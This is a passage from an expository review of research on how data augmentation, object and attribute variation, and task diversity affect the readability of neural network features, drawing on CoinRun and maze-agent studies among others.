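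The theorem is that the best solution has the form *g*(*x*) = *h*(*c*), where *h* is an invertible function, so the network keeps all of the content and nothing else. If the output depended on style, the two versions would give different activations and the first term would grow. Leaving out some of the content would keep the output from spreading as widely, which would lower the entropy.

The theorem doesn't guarantee readable features, because *h* can be any invertible function. Suppose the content is a coin's horizontal position *p* and vertical position *q*. A network with one channel for *p* + *q* and another for *p* − *q* has isolated the content by this definition, although neither channel tracks a position that people would name.

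The assumptions are also demanding. The function *f* must be smooth and invertible, so the image must reveal every property. A game screen breaks this condition when one object hides another. Every style property must have some chance of changing, and the properties must be continuous, which rules out a count of enemies. The output must have exactly as many dimensions as there are content properties. The network learns a mixture of content if there are too few dimensions, and uses any spare ones for style. Finally, the result assumes unlimited data and perfect training.

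Even when the theorem applies, a probe may still be able to predict the style. In simulations, von Kügelgen and colleagues could predict almost none of the style from the network's output when style and content were unrelated (*R*² of 0.07), but most of it when style depended on content (*R*² of 0.80), because the content then gave information about the style. A probe that recovers an enemy's colour after colour augmentation may therefore only be inferring it from the enemy's type.

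### Changing pixels or changing the scene

The same researchers compared augmentation with changes to the scene. They rendered images of seven kinds of object, such as teapots and hares, and trained networks to match pairs of images. They made some pairs by editing the pixels, and others by changing a property in the renderer and drawing the scene again, much as domain randomization does. In the table, the class score is the share of objects that a linear probe classified correctly; guessing would score about 0.14. The other columns show *R*².

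| Difference between the two images | Object class | Object position | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours distorted in the pixels | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Colours changed in the renderer | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Large random crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Positions changed in the renderer | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| Large crops and distorted colours | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Positions and colours changed in the renderer | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

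Distorting the colours removed information about the background colour, as the theory predicts, and cropping removed information about position. Neither transformation changes the object's class, so both should have preserved information about it. However, they did so reliably only when combined, whereas every change made in the renderer preserved it perfectly.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that pixel edits create variation that the original scenes never contained. The colour of each surface in their scenes varied only in hue, whereas colour distortion can change an image's colours in many more ways. Pixel edits may leave other regularities unchanged, and a network can use those instead of the object to match two images. For example, two crops of the same image usually share a background colour, so a network can match them by that colour unless the colours are also distorted.

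This is evidence for changing the environment itself when its code can be modified. Someone who has only recorded images should test combinations of transformations, because a transformation that seems harmless alone can still lead the network to ignore the object when combined with others.

### Hiding one feature so the network learns another

In supervised training, augmentation can also make a network learn a feature it would otherwise neglect. In *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed a case where every class has two distinctive features, such as an aeroplane's nose and tail. Most training images show both, and either is enough to identify the class.

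The paper proves that a simple three-layer convolutional network will usually learn only one feature per class. Small differences in the starting weights make the network learn one feature faster than the others. For example, once it can classify nearly all its training images by an animal's nose, it gains little from learning the tail. The network then misclassifies about half of the new images that show only one feature.

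If an augmentation covers the nose in some images and the tail in others, the network must learn both features to avoid errors. Cropping or covering part of an image can have this effect. Li and colleagues similarly treat colour changes as removing features that depend on colour.

Their accuracy tests are consistent with this. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a standard network classified 63.7% of test images correctly when trained without augmentation, 64.2% with colour changes, 66.9% with square patches covered and 69.3% with random crops. However, higher accuracy doesn't show that a network learned both features, and the proof covers only a simplified network and simplified images.

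A network with two features for each object may also be harder to study, because deleting one feature may hardly change the network's behaviour. Hiding objects can strengthen an unwanted feature too. Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a wall. If the coin is sometimes hidden in training images, the wall still predicts the reward, so detecting the wall becomes more useful to the agent. Separating the two requires levels where the coin is away from the wall.

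### Texture, shape and stylized images

Image classifiers often rely on texture where people rely on shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) showed this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, chose it 22.1% of the time. The percentage of these answers that match the shape is called the network's shape bias.

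Classifying ImageNet photographs may not require much knowledge of shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network whose features each depend on a patch only 9 pixels wide. Its five best guesses included the correct class for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. They also repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which replaced the textures but kept the outlines. When trained on these images, the small-patch network reached only 10.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. Recognizing the stylized images evidently required information from larger areas.

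Training ResNet-50 on the stylized images raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. Varying the textures made the network rely on the shapes, which stayed the same. Similarly, the robot arms that trained among changing surfaces had features for the red ball, whose colour never changed. A designer who wants shape features may therefore need to vary textures, whereas a simple reading of the diversity hypothesis would suggest varying shapes.

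Stylizing the images also removed useful information. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of image and then briefly on ordinary photographs raised it to 76.7%.

Simpler transformations can have a similar effect. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, added them to ResNet-50's training one after another:

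| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion added | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur added | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise added | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops no smaller than 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| All of these applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Random cropping itself increased the reliance on texture. Replacing it with central crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. A small crop may show only part of a dog's outline, but the fur looks the same in almost any crop. This fits the finding that crops preserve colour and remove position. Enlarging random patches, the most useful transformation in the single-picture experiments, can therefore make a network rely less on the features people use.

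A change in shape bias does not show that new shape features have formed. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on networks that had learned from ordinary photographs. In the convolutional layers of AlexNet, an older network, the probes identified an object's shape 77.9% of the time and its texture 65.6% of the time. The shape score fell in the later, fully connected layers. The network already contained shape information but made little use of it, so augmentation may mainly have changed the late layers.

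Neither study asked people to interpret individual features. "Elephant skin" is as clear a description of a feature as "elephant shape", but a rater could confuse the two because almost every patch of elephant skin in ordinary photographs belongs to an elephant. Images that combine one object's shape with another's texture would let the rater check whether a feature detects shape or texture.

### Mixing images

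Some augmentations combine two images. Mixup averages them pixel by pixel and averages their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)x_2,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_1+(1-\lambda)y_2$$

With *λ* = 0.7, blending a dog image with a cat image gives a blurred double image labeled "70% dog, 30% cat". CutMix instead pastes a rectangle from one image onto the other and splits the label according to the area each image covers.

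Both methods improve accuracy. In the CIFAR-100 tests by Li and colleagues, Mixup raised it from 63.7% to 67.4% and CutMix to 71.5%. Their theory explains this by how strongly the network's filters match the features of each class, a quantity they write as Φ:

$$\Phi_{\text{mixed}}\ge\frac{0.6}{0.6-C_2-C_3}\,\Phi_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Here *C*<sub>2</sub> is how much mixing weakens an image's own features, and *C*<sub>3</sub> is how much it strengthens features from other classes. If they are 0.1 and 0.2, the match must be at least twice as strong. The network has to respond more strongly to the dog because the mixed image also contains a faint cat.

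Stronger features aren't necessarily easier to interpret. *Analyzing Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Model Interpretability* (2023) compared networks on agreement with human judgments, faithfulness of explanations to the network's behaviour, and the number of concepts people could recognize. Mixing training samples generally lowered the scores of attribution maps, which show the pixels that most affected an answer.

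Mixing images makes the training data more varied and improves accuracy, but it makes the maps worse. This is a problem for the idea that more variety improves both generalization and interpretability. But mixing adds an unusual kind of variety, because it produces things like half-transparent cats, which don't appear in ordinary photographs.

The mixed labels may also distort some tests of these maps. A deletion test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how quickly the network's confidence falls. CutMix trains a network to lower its confidence in proportion to the area covered, so removing a few important pixels might reduce confidence only slightly. The map would then score poorly even if the features were as readable as before. Training with mixed images but unmixed labels would help distinguish this effect from a real loss of readability.

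Different mixing methods can also have opposite effects. *FMix* (2020) used a score based on Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activations by their effect on the answer. The score, which should rise if more of the early features contribute, was 146 with ordinary training, 162 with Mixup and 131 with CutMix. According to *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation*, every such method in effect restrains the first layer's weights, so mixing may change early features directly. This doesn't show whether those features become easier to read.

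*An approach based on class activation maps* (2025) found few studies focused on how data augmentation affects interpretability, and criticized an earlier comparison of five augmentations for training only one network per augmentation. Differences in the starting weights could explain some of that comparison's results.

### Hand-made augmentations in self-supervised models

Many self-supervised methods train a network to match two versions of each image. They depend on augmentation because the network would have nothing to learn from identical versions. In *Disentangling the Effects of Data Augmentation and Format Transform in Self-Supervised Learning*, Kalibhat, Morningstar and colleagues (2023) tested how much the usual hand-made augmentations matter: cropping, flipping, colour changes, conversion to grey, blurring and solarization, which inverts bright pixels. With each of three methods,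 removing any one of these lowered the accuracy of linear probes on ImageNet. Removing cropping lowered it most, followed by removing conversion to grey.

Kalibhat and colleagues added more variety by breaking images down into waves with a Fourier transform, changing or removing some of the waves, and rebuilding the images. This produced textures that are hard to create by editing pixels. Adding these images raised probe accuracy by a further 0.4 to 1.3 points across four methods.

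They also tried an alternative to augmentation, in which one network received the ordinary image, another received its description as waves, and training matched their outputs. Without augmentation, this improved probe accuracy by 16% over using the ordinary image alone. Some of the benefit of augmentation may come from having two descriptions of the same thing. Combining the wave description with augmentation worked better still.

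These experiments used ResNet-50 and ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, so they don't show what larger models need. A much larger set of photographs contains more natural variation in colour and lighting, which might make some hand-made transformations unnecessary. Methods that train a network to fill in hidden parts of an image should also depend less on these transformations, because they have something to learn even without colour changes.

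### Augmentation in game agents

An image classifier's training label usually stays correct after a crop or a flip. A game agent needs a stricter condition. If *φ* transforms the screen *s*, the best policy *π*\* and the expected future reward *V*\* should both stay the same:

$$\pi^*(\varphi(s))=\pi^*(s),\qquad V^*(\varphi(s))=V^*(s)$$

Recolouring the background of CoinRun meets this condition, but mirroring the screen doesn't, because it puts the coin on the left while moving right is still the rewarded action in the training data. Swapping the left and right actions would correct this, but the agent would then train on levels that never occur in the game. Cropping can remove the speed display in the top left corner, which the agent needs because it has no memory. A pasted rectangle may hide a saw just when the agent has to jump.

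Occasional errors like these don't have to ruin training. In their original CoinRun experiments, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues found that pasting coloured rectangles over the screen improved performance on new levels. They measured how many levels agents completed, so the result doesn't show whether the object detectors also became more readable.

Recolouring existing levels may not make the detectors in layer 2b as readable as training on new levels would. That layer's readability rose with the number of levels, and recolouring 100 levels a thousand times still gives only 100 arrangements of platforms and saws. An agent could learn to ignore the colours and memorize the arrangements. Recolouring seems more promising for the first layer, which can otherwise pick out CoinRun's objects by memorizing a few colour patterns.

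An agent can also satisfy the condition even if its activations differ between the two versions of a screen. The cart-pole agents described earlier, for example, learned to act on many backgrounds but still represented them differently. The penalty that reduced these differences works like the first term in von Kügelgen and colleagues' objective. If the penalty uses a transformation that removes information the agent needs, it will train the network to ignore that information.

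Augmentation can replace new environments when existing images already contain the relevant situations and only their appearance needs to vary. It cannot supply new objects, consequences of actions or combinations of events. For a platform game, the main options compare as follows:

| Transformation | Variation it can replace | Information it can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Recolouring the screen | New colour schemes and lighting | Which enemies are dangerous, if colour shows this |
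| Cropping or shifting | Small changes in camera position | Status displays and objects near the edge |
| Pasting rectangles | Clutter and partly hidden objects | Hazards that require an immediate response |
| Mirroring, with actions swapped | Levels that run the other way | The direction of the goal, if it is always the same |
| Replacing textures | New surface designs | The difference between ice and stone, if ice is slippery |
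| Mixing two screens | No situation that occurs in the game | Which screen the action should respond to |

The last column depends on the rules of the game, so a designer can check much of it before training. For example, the designer can show the original screens to one group of people and the transformed screens to another, and ask which action they would take. If the two groups choose differently, the transformation has probably removed something the agent needs.

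## Varying which objects appear and which attributes go together

A designer who wants an agent to recognize enemies in a platform game can add more kinds of enemy, or let each kind appear in more colours, sizes and places. If the game has ten enemies and each has its own colour, an agent can tell them apart by colour and ignore their shapes. It can still do this if the designer adds ten more enemies, each with its own new colour, but not if the original ten each appear in a random colour every time.

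In terms of the training distribution, adding objects lengthens the list of values an attribute can take. Breaking a correlation changes how often those values occur together. The correlation is completely gone when

$$P(\text{colour},\text{shape})=P(\text{colour})\,P(\text{shape})$$

so that knowing an enemy's colour says nothing about its shape. The diversity hypothesis doesn't distinguish between these changes, because both make the training data more diverse at the level of objects.

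### More kinds of object

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, studied an agent that follows written instructions in a simulated 3D room. In one experiment, the room contained two objects, and the instruction was either to find a named object, such as a box, or to find something that was not a box. The agent practised finding every object by name, but practised the "not" instructions with only some of the names. The researchers then tested "not" with other names, where guessing would succeed half the time:

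| Names practised with "not" | Accuracy with those names | Accuracy with other names |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

With six names, the agent did worse than chance because it often went to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect it had learned "not a box" as a label for a list of the other five objects, which doesn't help with a new name. Learning 100 such lists is much harder, so a general rule becomes more useful.

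They also tested agents on new combinations of familiar attributes. For example, an agent might practise with red balls, red hats and blue balls, and then have to find a blue hat. Agents in a 3D environment succeeded 97% of the time and agents in a flat grid 91%, but with only five agents in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

How an agent views objects had a clearer effect. An agent that walked up to the objects succeeded with every new combination, while a nearly identical network that received only the first image of each episode chose correctly 80% of the time. A moving camera adds variety even if the objects stay the same, because it shows each one from many angles and distances.

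These experiments measured only behaviour. An agent that handles "not" correctly with new names must have learned something general, but nobody checked whether any part of its network responds to "not" in a way people could interpret.

### Familiar values in new combinations

Uselis and colleagues looked at a network's features while controlling exactly which combinations it trained on. They chose two attributes, such as colour and shape, with *n* values each. This gives a grid of *n*² combinations, and each value appears in *k* of them during training. With *n* = 4 and *k* = 2, the grid looks like this:

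| | Square | Circle | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | seen | seen | new | new |
| Green | new | seen | seen | new |
| Blue | new | new | seen | seen |
| Yellow | seen | new | new | seen |

Every colour and every shape occurs equally often, so the network is trained on all of them. The test measures whether the network can identify both the colour and the shape in the eight new combinations. Each combination also comes in many versions. For example, 8 positions and 12 rotations would turn the eight training combinations into 768 images.

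The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on several sets of simple images, including coloured digits and abstract shapes. They measured accuracy on new combinations, and also trained linear probes on the finished network's features, using examples of every combination. Finally, they calculated the linear factorization score *R*², which is high when a "red square" vector is close to a red vector plus a square vector. As the share of combinations in training grew, the features went through three phases:

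| Share of combinations in training | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on new combinations | Linear factorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Below 80% | About the same as guessing | Poor |
| About 25–75% | Close to 100% | 60–80% | Improving |
| Over 75% | Close to 100% | Over 90% on most datasets | *R*² above 0.8 |

In the middle phase, a probe can recover colour and shape almost perfectly, but the network still often misnames them in new combinations. Someone who relied on the probe would conclude that the network had good features for both long before those features combined in a simple way.

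An *R*² of 0.8 is a high standard here, because the grids had between 8 and 60 values per attribute and a layer with a separate channel for every combination would score at most 0.22. The colour and shape vectors also became nearly perpendicular, so changing the colour barely moved the activations along the directions for shape.

However, designers can't apply the three-quarters threshold to every grid. With three values per attribute and two combinations for each value (*k* = 2), the networks trained on two thirds of the grid, yet accuracy at naming digits fell by about 78% on new combinations. Adding more values while keeping *k* fixed improved accuracy, even though it lowered the share of combinations in training. Networks may separate the attributes less on small grids because small grids are easier to memorize.

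The accuracies are also somewhat optimistic, because Uselis and colleagues chose the best point in each training run by its accuracy on the new combinations, which a designer normally can't do.

### More images of the same combinations

Quadrupling the number of training images hardly improved accuracy on new combinations of attributes. In this experiment, each attribute had three values and each value appeared in only one combination. The training set grew from 7,500 to 30,000 images for two datasets, and up to 120,000 for two others, but accuracy was still 60–80% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones.

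This is an extreme test, because the attributes were perfectly correlated. If every red object is a square, a network can predict both colour and shape from colour alone, and more images of red squares can't correct this. But extra images also failed to help in a test on photographs of real objects, where each attribute value appeared in two combinations.

A comparison on coloured digits keeps the number of training images at 60,000 and changes only the share of attribute combinations they include. With 40% of the combinations, ResNet-50 was right about 66.0% of the time on new combinations, and with 80% it was right 95.1% of the time. A vision transformer improved from 71.0% to 94.5%. Abstract shapes were harder, and even with 13 of 14 combinations for each value, ResNet-50 reached only 80.1% and the transformer 66.0%.

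For a game designer, this means a million screens with only green slimes and red bats may be less useful than a smaller number that also includes red slimes and green bats. Recording which combinations an environment produces is also useful, because the number of levels doesn't show this.

### When two combinations per value are enough

Once a network has linearly factored features, it takes far fewer combinations to train a classifier on them. Suppose a layer in the four-by-four example gives these activations:

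| Image | Activations |
|---|---|
| Red circle | (5, 1) |
| Green circle | (2, 1) |
| Green triangle | (2, 4) |

The step from green circle to red circle is (3, 0). If the features are additive, changing green to red has the same effect on any shape. The green triangle is at (2, 4), so the red triangle must be at (2, 4) + (3, 0) = (5, 4). Adding such steps in sequence gives the position of every new combination in the grid.

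Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to identify all *n*(*n* − 2) new combinations. With two combinations per value, the training set provides 2*n* equations of the form

$$\bar f_{\text{colour},\text{shape}}=\bar f+u_{\text{colour}}+u_{\text{shape}}$$

and there are 2*n* unknown vectors *u*. One equation is redundant, because adding a constant to every colour vector and subtracting it from every shape vector changes nothing. Requiring the colour vectors to add up to zero removes this ambiguity.

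The proof makes several assumptions:

- The features are exactly additive, whereas the trained networks only came close.
- The colour and shape vectors together span 2*n* − 1 dimensions. This can fail for attributes such as size, whose values may all lie along a line or curve.
- All training combinations occur equally often, and properties such as position vary in the same way within each.
- The combinations form a single ring, as in the table above.

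The last assumption fails if, for example, red and green objects are always squares or circles, while blue and yellow ones are always triangles or stars. Each value still appears in two combinations, but no chain of steps connects the two groups, so the data don't determine how the network should represent a red triangle.

The theorem shows that a classifier needs fewer labelled combinations when it is trained on features that are already factored. It does not show that a network can learn factored features from two combinations per value. In the experiments, learning factored features took most of the combinations in the grid.

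Feature vectors from large pretrained models work for some new combinations of attributes. Uselis and colleagues estimated these vectors for several models, using two combinations per value, and used them to classify new combinations. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, did best on colours, while DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, did best on shape, size and orientation. The best model for each dataset passed 90% on some attributes, but none was reliable on all of them.

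### Must features be additive?

Good performance on new combinations doesn't by itself prove that a network's features are additive, because the network might handle those combinations in some other way. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, 2026) work out when such performance would prove it. They consider two-valued attributes and a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on fixed features. The classifier must identify every combination correctly, and give the same probabilities, whichever permitted training set it gets.

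Under these conditions, the features must be additive, and the step that changes one attribute must be perpendicular to the step that changes any other. Features with this structure are also enough for the classifier to succeed.

If colour and shape lie in perpendicular directions, someone can delete the colour direction from a layer without changing the shape information, which makes ablation easier to interpret. Individual channels could still be unreadable mixtures, as in the rotated layer described earlier.

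The conditions are idealized, since real classifiers give slightly different probabilities after retraining, and a real network learns its features from one dataset instead of having them fixed in advance. In pretrained image models, Uselis and colleagues found factorization scores of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Models with higher scores were generally more accurate on new combinations. The average similarity between directions for different attributes, where zero means perpendicular, was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

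Both this work and the 2025 experiments measured features at the end of the network, so they don't show at which layer factorization arises. A late layer could combine the attributes additively even if the layers before it mix them. Calculating the score at every layer would help to find where factorization arises.

### Which of two matching attributes a network represents

If every triangle in the training images is red, colour and shape predict the label equally well. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested which one a network represents. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They made two of these attributes match perfectly, trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to predict the label, and then used linear probes on late layers.

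The networks represented one attribute better than the other. When colour and shape matched, probes recovered colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In two of AlexNet's late layers, shape was harder to recover after training than with random weights. When shape and texture matched, probes recovered shape better than texture.

This order (colour, then shape, then texture) matched the order of probe accuracy in the untrained networks. Probing an untrained copy is therefore a way to predict, with little compute, which of two correlated attributes a network will favour. Hermann and Lampinen probed only late layers, so their results don't show whether earlier layers kept more information about the neglected attribute.

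When the correlation was weakened so that one attribute always gave the right label and the other matched it only some of the time, training made the reliable attribute easier to recover. The other attribute generally stayed as easy to recover as before or became harder. The strength of the correlation made little difference until the attributes matched about 90% of the time. A designer may therefore not have to remove a correlation completely, provided the attribute that matters always gives the right label.

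If neither attribute is fully reliable, a network can rely more on the easier one, even if it is the less reliable of the two. Hermann and Lampinen tested this with strings of binary digits containing an easy clue and one that required a more complicated calculation. The network relied more on the easy clue even when that clue was right only 80% of the time and the difficult one was right 90% of the time. Noise in the labels or rewards could have a similar effect in a game, by making the intended feature look less reliable than it is.

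### Agents that run past the coin

CoinRun's levels vary in many ways, but the coin is always at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what earned the reward in training.

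Training on 100,000 levels was enough to produce object detectors that the CoinRun team rated as readable. But the coin was at the end of every one of those levels, so adding more of them could not separate the coin from the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues also tested the value function on 950 images from different stages of the levels. The predicted value was much higher at the end than elsewhere, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference. When they let the agent pass through the wall at the end, it kept going in all 114 episodes where it reached the wall, although the predicted value was highest just before the wall. Apparently, the policy had learned to move right and the value function had learned to respond to the wall.

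This is a problem for ratings based on the value function. A person might correctly conclude that a wall feature raises the predicted value, then wrongly conclude that reaching the wall is the agent's goal. Also checking the feature's effect on the agent's actions would reveal the mistake.

A readable coin detector doesn't show that an agent is trying to reach coins, either. The researchers tested the CoinRun team's published agent, which has such a detector in layer 2b, on levels with moved coins, and it ran past them too. The label "coin" can correctly describe what activates a feature and still suggest the wrong explanation of the agent's behaviour. Ruling this out requires testing the agent on levels where the coin isn't at the end.

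The same problem can occur with an object's appearance. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This fits the order Hermann and Lampinen found, with colour before shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the preference for colour in a simpler five-by-five maze.

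How often objects occur also matters, even when the objects themselves are familiar. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

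### How much random placement helps

Agents trained with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of levels ran to the end without it roughly a third as often as agents trained with the coin always at the end. Placing the coin randomly in more levels reduced these failures further.

When the coin was moved, agents that had always trained with it at the end of the level still collected it slightly more often than they would have by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated the accidental rate by making the coin invisible. The coin therefore had some influence on these agents, but too little to override their habit of moving right.

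*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents that trained with the coin at random positions in only the rightmost 20% of the level, and then collected coins placed anywhere.

Agents in mazes needed more variation. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a square region in that corner, and increased the region's width from 1 to 16. Agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a shortcut until the region was quite large.

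One possible reason for the difference is that following the shortcut loses more reward in CoinRun than in the maze. A CoinRun agent that always runs to the end may jump over the coin and get nothing, while a maze agent that heads for the top right still ends up near the cheese and can find it from there. A few clear exceptions may therefore be more effective than many small shifts in position, although no experiment has compared the two in the same game.

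### Cheese detectors in the maze network

The 11 cheese-tracking channels that Mini and colleagues found belong to one of these maze agents. They come after the first residual block in the network's second main group of layers. Each channel is a 16 by 16 map, and channel 55, which has a clear response, is active at the position that corresponds to the cheese.

The researchers looked for such channels only at that point, so other layers may also have them. Still, the 11 channels show that the agent could detect the cheese, so its failure had another cause.

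To find out when the agent used this information, Mini and colleagues ran it in 5,239 mazes where the path to the cheese split off from the path to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model could predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances:

- from the cheese to the top right corner, in a straight line;
- from the split to the cheese, in a straight line;
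- from the split to the cheese, along the path.

The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was closer to the split in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the path.

Swapping in the channels' activations from other mazes gave similar results. In example mazes, the agent went to the other maze's cheese position if it was near the corner and ignored it if it was far from the corner. The detectors responded in both cases, but later layers used their output only when the cheese was near its usual place.

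The researchers also measured how well they could send the agent to chosen squares. Their score was an average of the probability of each correct step, so a score of 1 means the agent always takes the direct path. In 13 by 13 mazes, raising one activation in channel 55 gave a score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. Some squares were much easier to target than others, and the edits worked less well further from the path to the top right corner, so the location shortcut still affected the edited agent.

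They could also change each tendency separately. They recorded the agent's activations in a maze with and without the cheese, and took the difference as a cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the agent played made it much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a similar vector for the corner by comparing mazes in which the path reached different heights. Adding the corner vector sent the agent towards the corner more often, but subtracting it had no effect. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects.

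These results mean that a network trained on correlated data can have a readable cheese detector in its middle layers and still behave wrongly. Finding the problem requires looking for features that track the cheese's usual location as well as the cheese itself, and finding out which of them controls the action when they favour different actions.

### Attributions with the wrong sign

The sign of an attribution can mislead when objects always occur together, as with the coin and the wall described earlier. Similarly, on one screen, the CoinRun agent's saw detector lowered the value at one position and raised it at the adjacent one. When Langosco and colleagues calculated how each pixel affected the value function in their own agents, saws also sometimes appeared to raise the value, so they considered only the size of each effect.

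The CoinRun team's best guess was that correlations in the levels caused this, either between neighbouring pixels or between objects. Extending the coin-and-wall example shows how a few exceptions would help. Suppose the value function adds *a* points when a coin is visible and *b* points when the wall is visible, and that in reality the coin is worth 2 points and the wall nothing. If a share *p* of the relevant screens show the coin without the wall, and the rest show both, the average squared error is

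$$E(a,b)=(1-p)(a+b-2)^2+p\,(a-2)^2$$

The table gives the error for four possible solutions:

| Points for the coin | Points for the wall | Error if *p* = 0 | Error if *p* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.08 |

When the coin and wall always appear together, all four solutions have no error, even the last, which ignores the coin. Once a few screens show the coin alone, only the correct solution has no error. This may partly explain why moving the coin in 2% of levels changed behaviour so much. However, the wrong solutions have only a small error, so training may take a long time to remove them, and a real network has many more ways to combine its features.

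If this explanation is right, agents trained with randomly placed coins should have fewer attributions with the wrong sign for coins and walls. Nobody seems to have tested this, although it would only require calculating attributions for agents whose training levels differ in how often the coin is moved.

If the cause is correlation between neighbouring pixels, random placement would not solve the problem for saws. The parts of a saw always appear together, and a designer can't separate them without changing what a saw looks like. In that case, it would make more sense to add up the attribution over the whole saw before interpreting its sign. If one part raises the value by one point and the part next to it lowers it by three, the whole saw lowers the value by two, as it should.

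## Varying the rules and the tasks

Moving the coin or recolouring the enemies does not change the rules of a game. CoinRun's rules never changed, and the later layers of the agent trained on it were mostly hard to decipher. If the diversity hypothesis is right, those layers should become readable when the rules or the tasks vary.

To test this directly, one could train three copies of the same agent, one with a single jump height, one with ten and one with a hundred, and have people rate features from the same late layer of each. Most of the evidence is less direct. Some studies use linear probes, which don't test readability, and others measure only performance. Much of the evidence also comes from varying the tasks while keeping the rules fixed. For example, an agent may have to count enemies as well as avoid them, while the enemies behave as before.

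### From one task to sixteen

In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of tasks that small transformers learned, then examined their internals. Some learned up to 16 tasks with whole numbers, such as adding, finding the greatest common divisor and reversing the digits. Others learned to calculate up to 16 properties of permutations, which are reorderings of the numbers from 1 to *n*. For example, the permutation 3, 1, 4, 2 has two descents, because a smaller number immediately follows a larger one in two places.

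The researchers then trained linear probes on each network's final layer to predict the answers to tasks the network had never practised. With whole numbers, *R*² rose steadily from 0.200 after training on one task to 0.371 after training on sixteen. With permutations, the averages were:

| Properties in training | None (random weights) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R*² for other properties | 0.215 | 0.207 | 0.259 | 0.272 | 0.308 | 0.301 |

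A network trained on a single property was no better than one with random weights at representing the others, and the best networks gained only about 0.09 over that baseline. Meng and colleagues don't report an untrained score for whole numbers, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.371 score comes from training.

Every network trained for 20,000 steps of 64 examples. If the tasks were equally common, a network trained on one task saw about 1.28 million examples of it, and a network trained on sixteen saw about 80,000 of each. Extra practice therefore can't explain the higher scores. Accuracy at addition fell from 86% with eight tasks to 35% with sixteen, while probe scores for unpractised tasks kept rising. But long training on one task might make a network lose information that shorter training would have kept, and the probe experiments don't rule this out.

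Probes outside the late layers also improved with the number of whole-number tasks. Scores were generally highest after the second and third of the four blocks of layers, and slightly lower at the end. The improvement also depended on the architecture, since Meng and colleagues found no such trend when they repeated the whole-number experiment with a simpler network, a multilayer perceptron with one block. They don't know why, but suggest that a transformer's token-based structure may make it easier to build representations that suit several tasks.

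For learning a new task, the choice of training tasks mattered more than their number. The researchers trained transformers on different sets of tasks, then gave each one 20 examples of a new task, finding the previous whole number. A transformer trained on four tasks then answered 0.3% of new questions correctly, and one trained on eight answered 72%. The eight tasks included finding the next whole number, and without that task the score was 17%. The set of sixteen tasks also included it, but a transformer trained on that set scored 21%, or 36% with twice as much training.

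Related tasks also led to related representations. Recoils are the descents of a permutation's inverse, so a network that counts descents and one that counts recoils do the same calculation on different inputs. When Meng and colleagues gave one network a permutation and the other its inverse, their final layers were more alike than when both networks received the same permutation. The same was true of all eight pairs of related properties. The task therefore shapes what a late layer represents, though nobody checked whether people could read those representations.

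### Why many tasks can separate the underlying quantities

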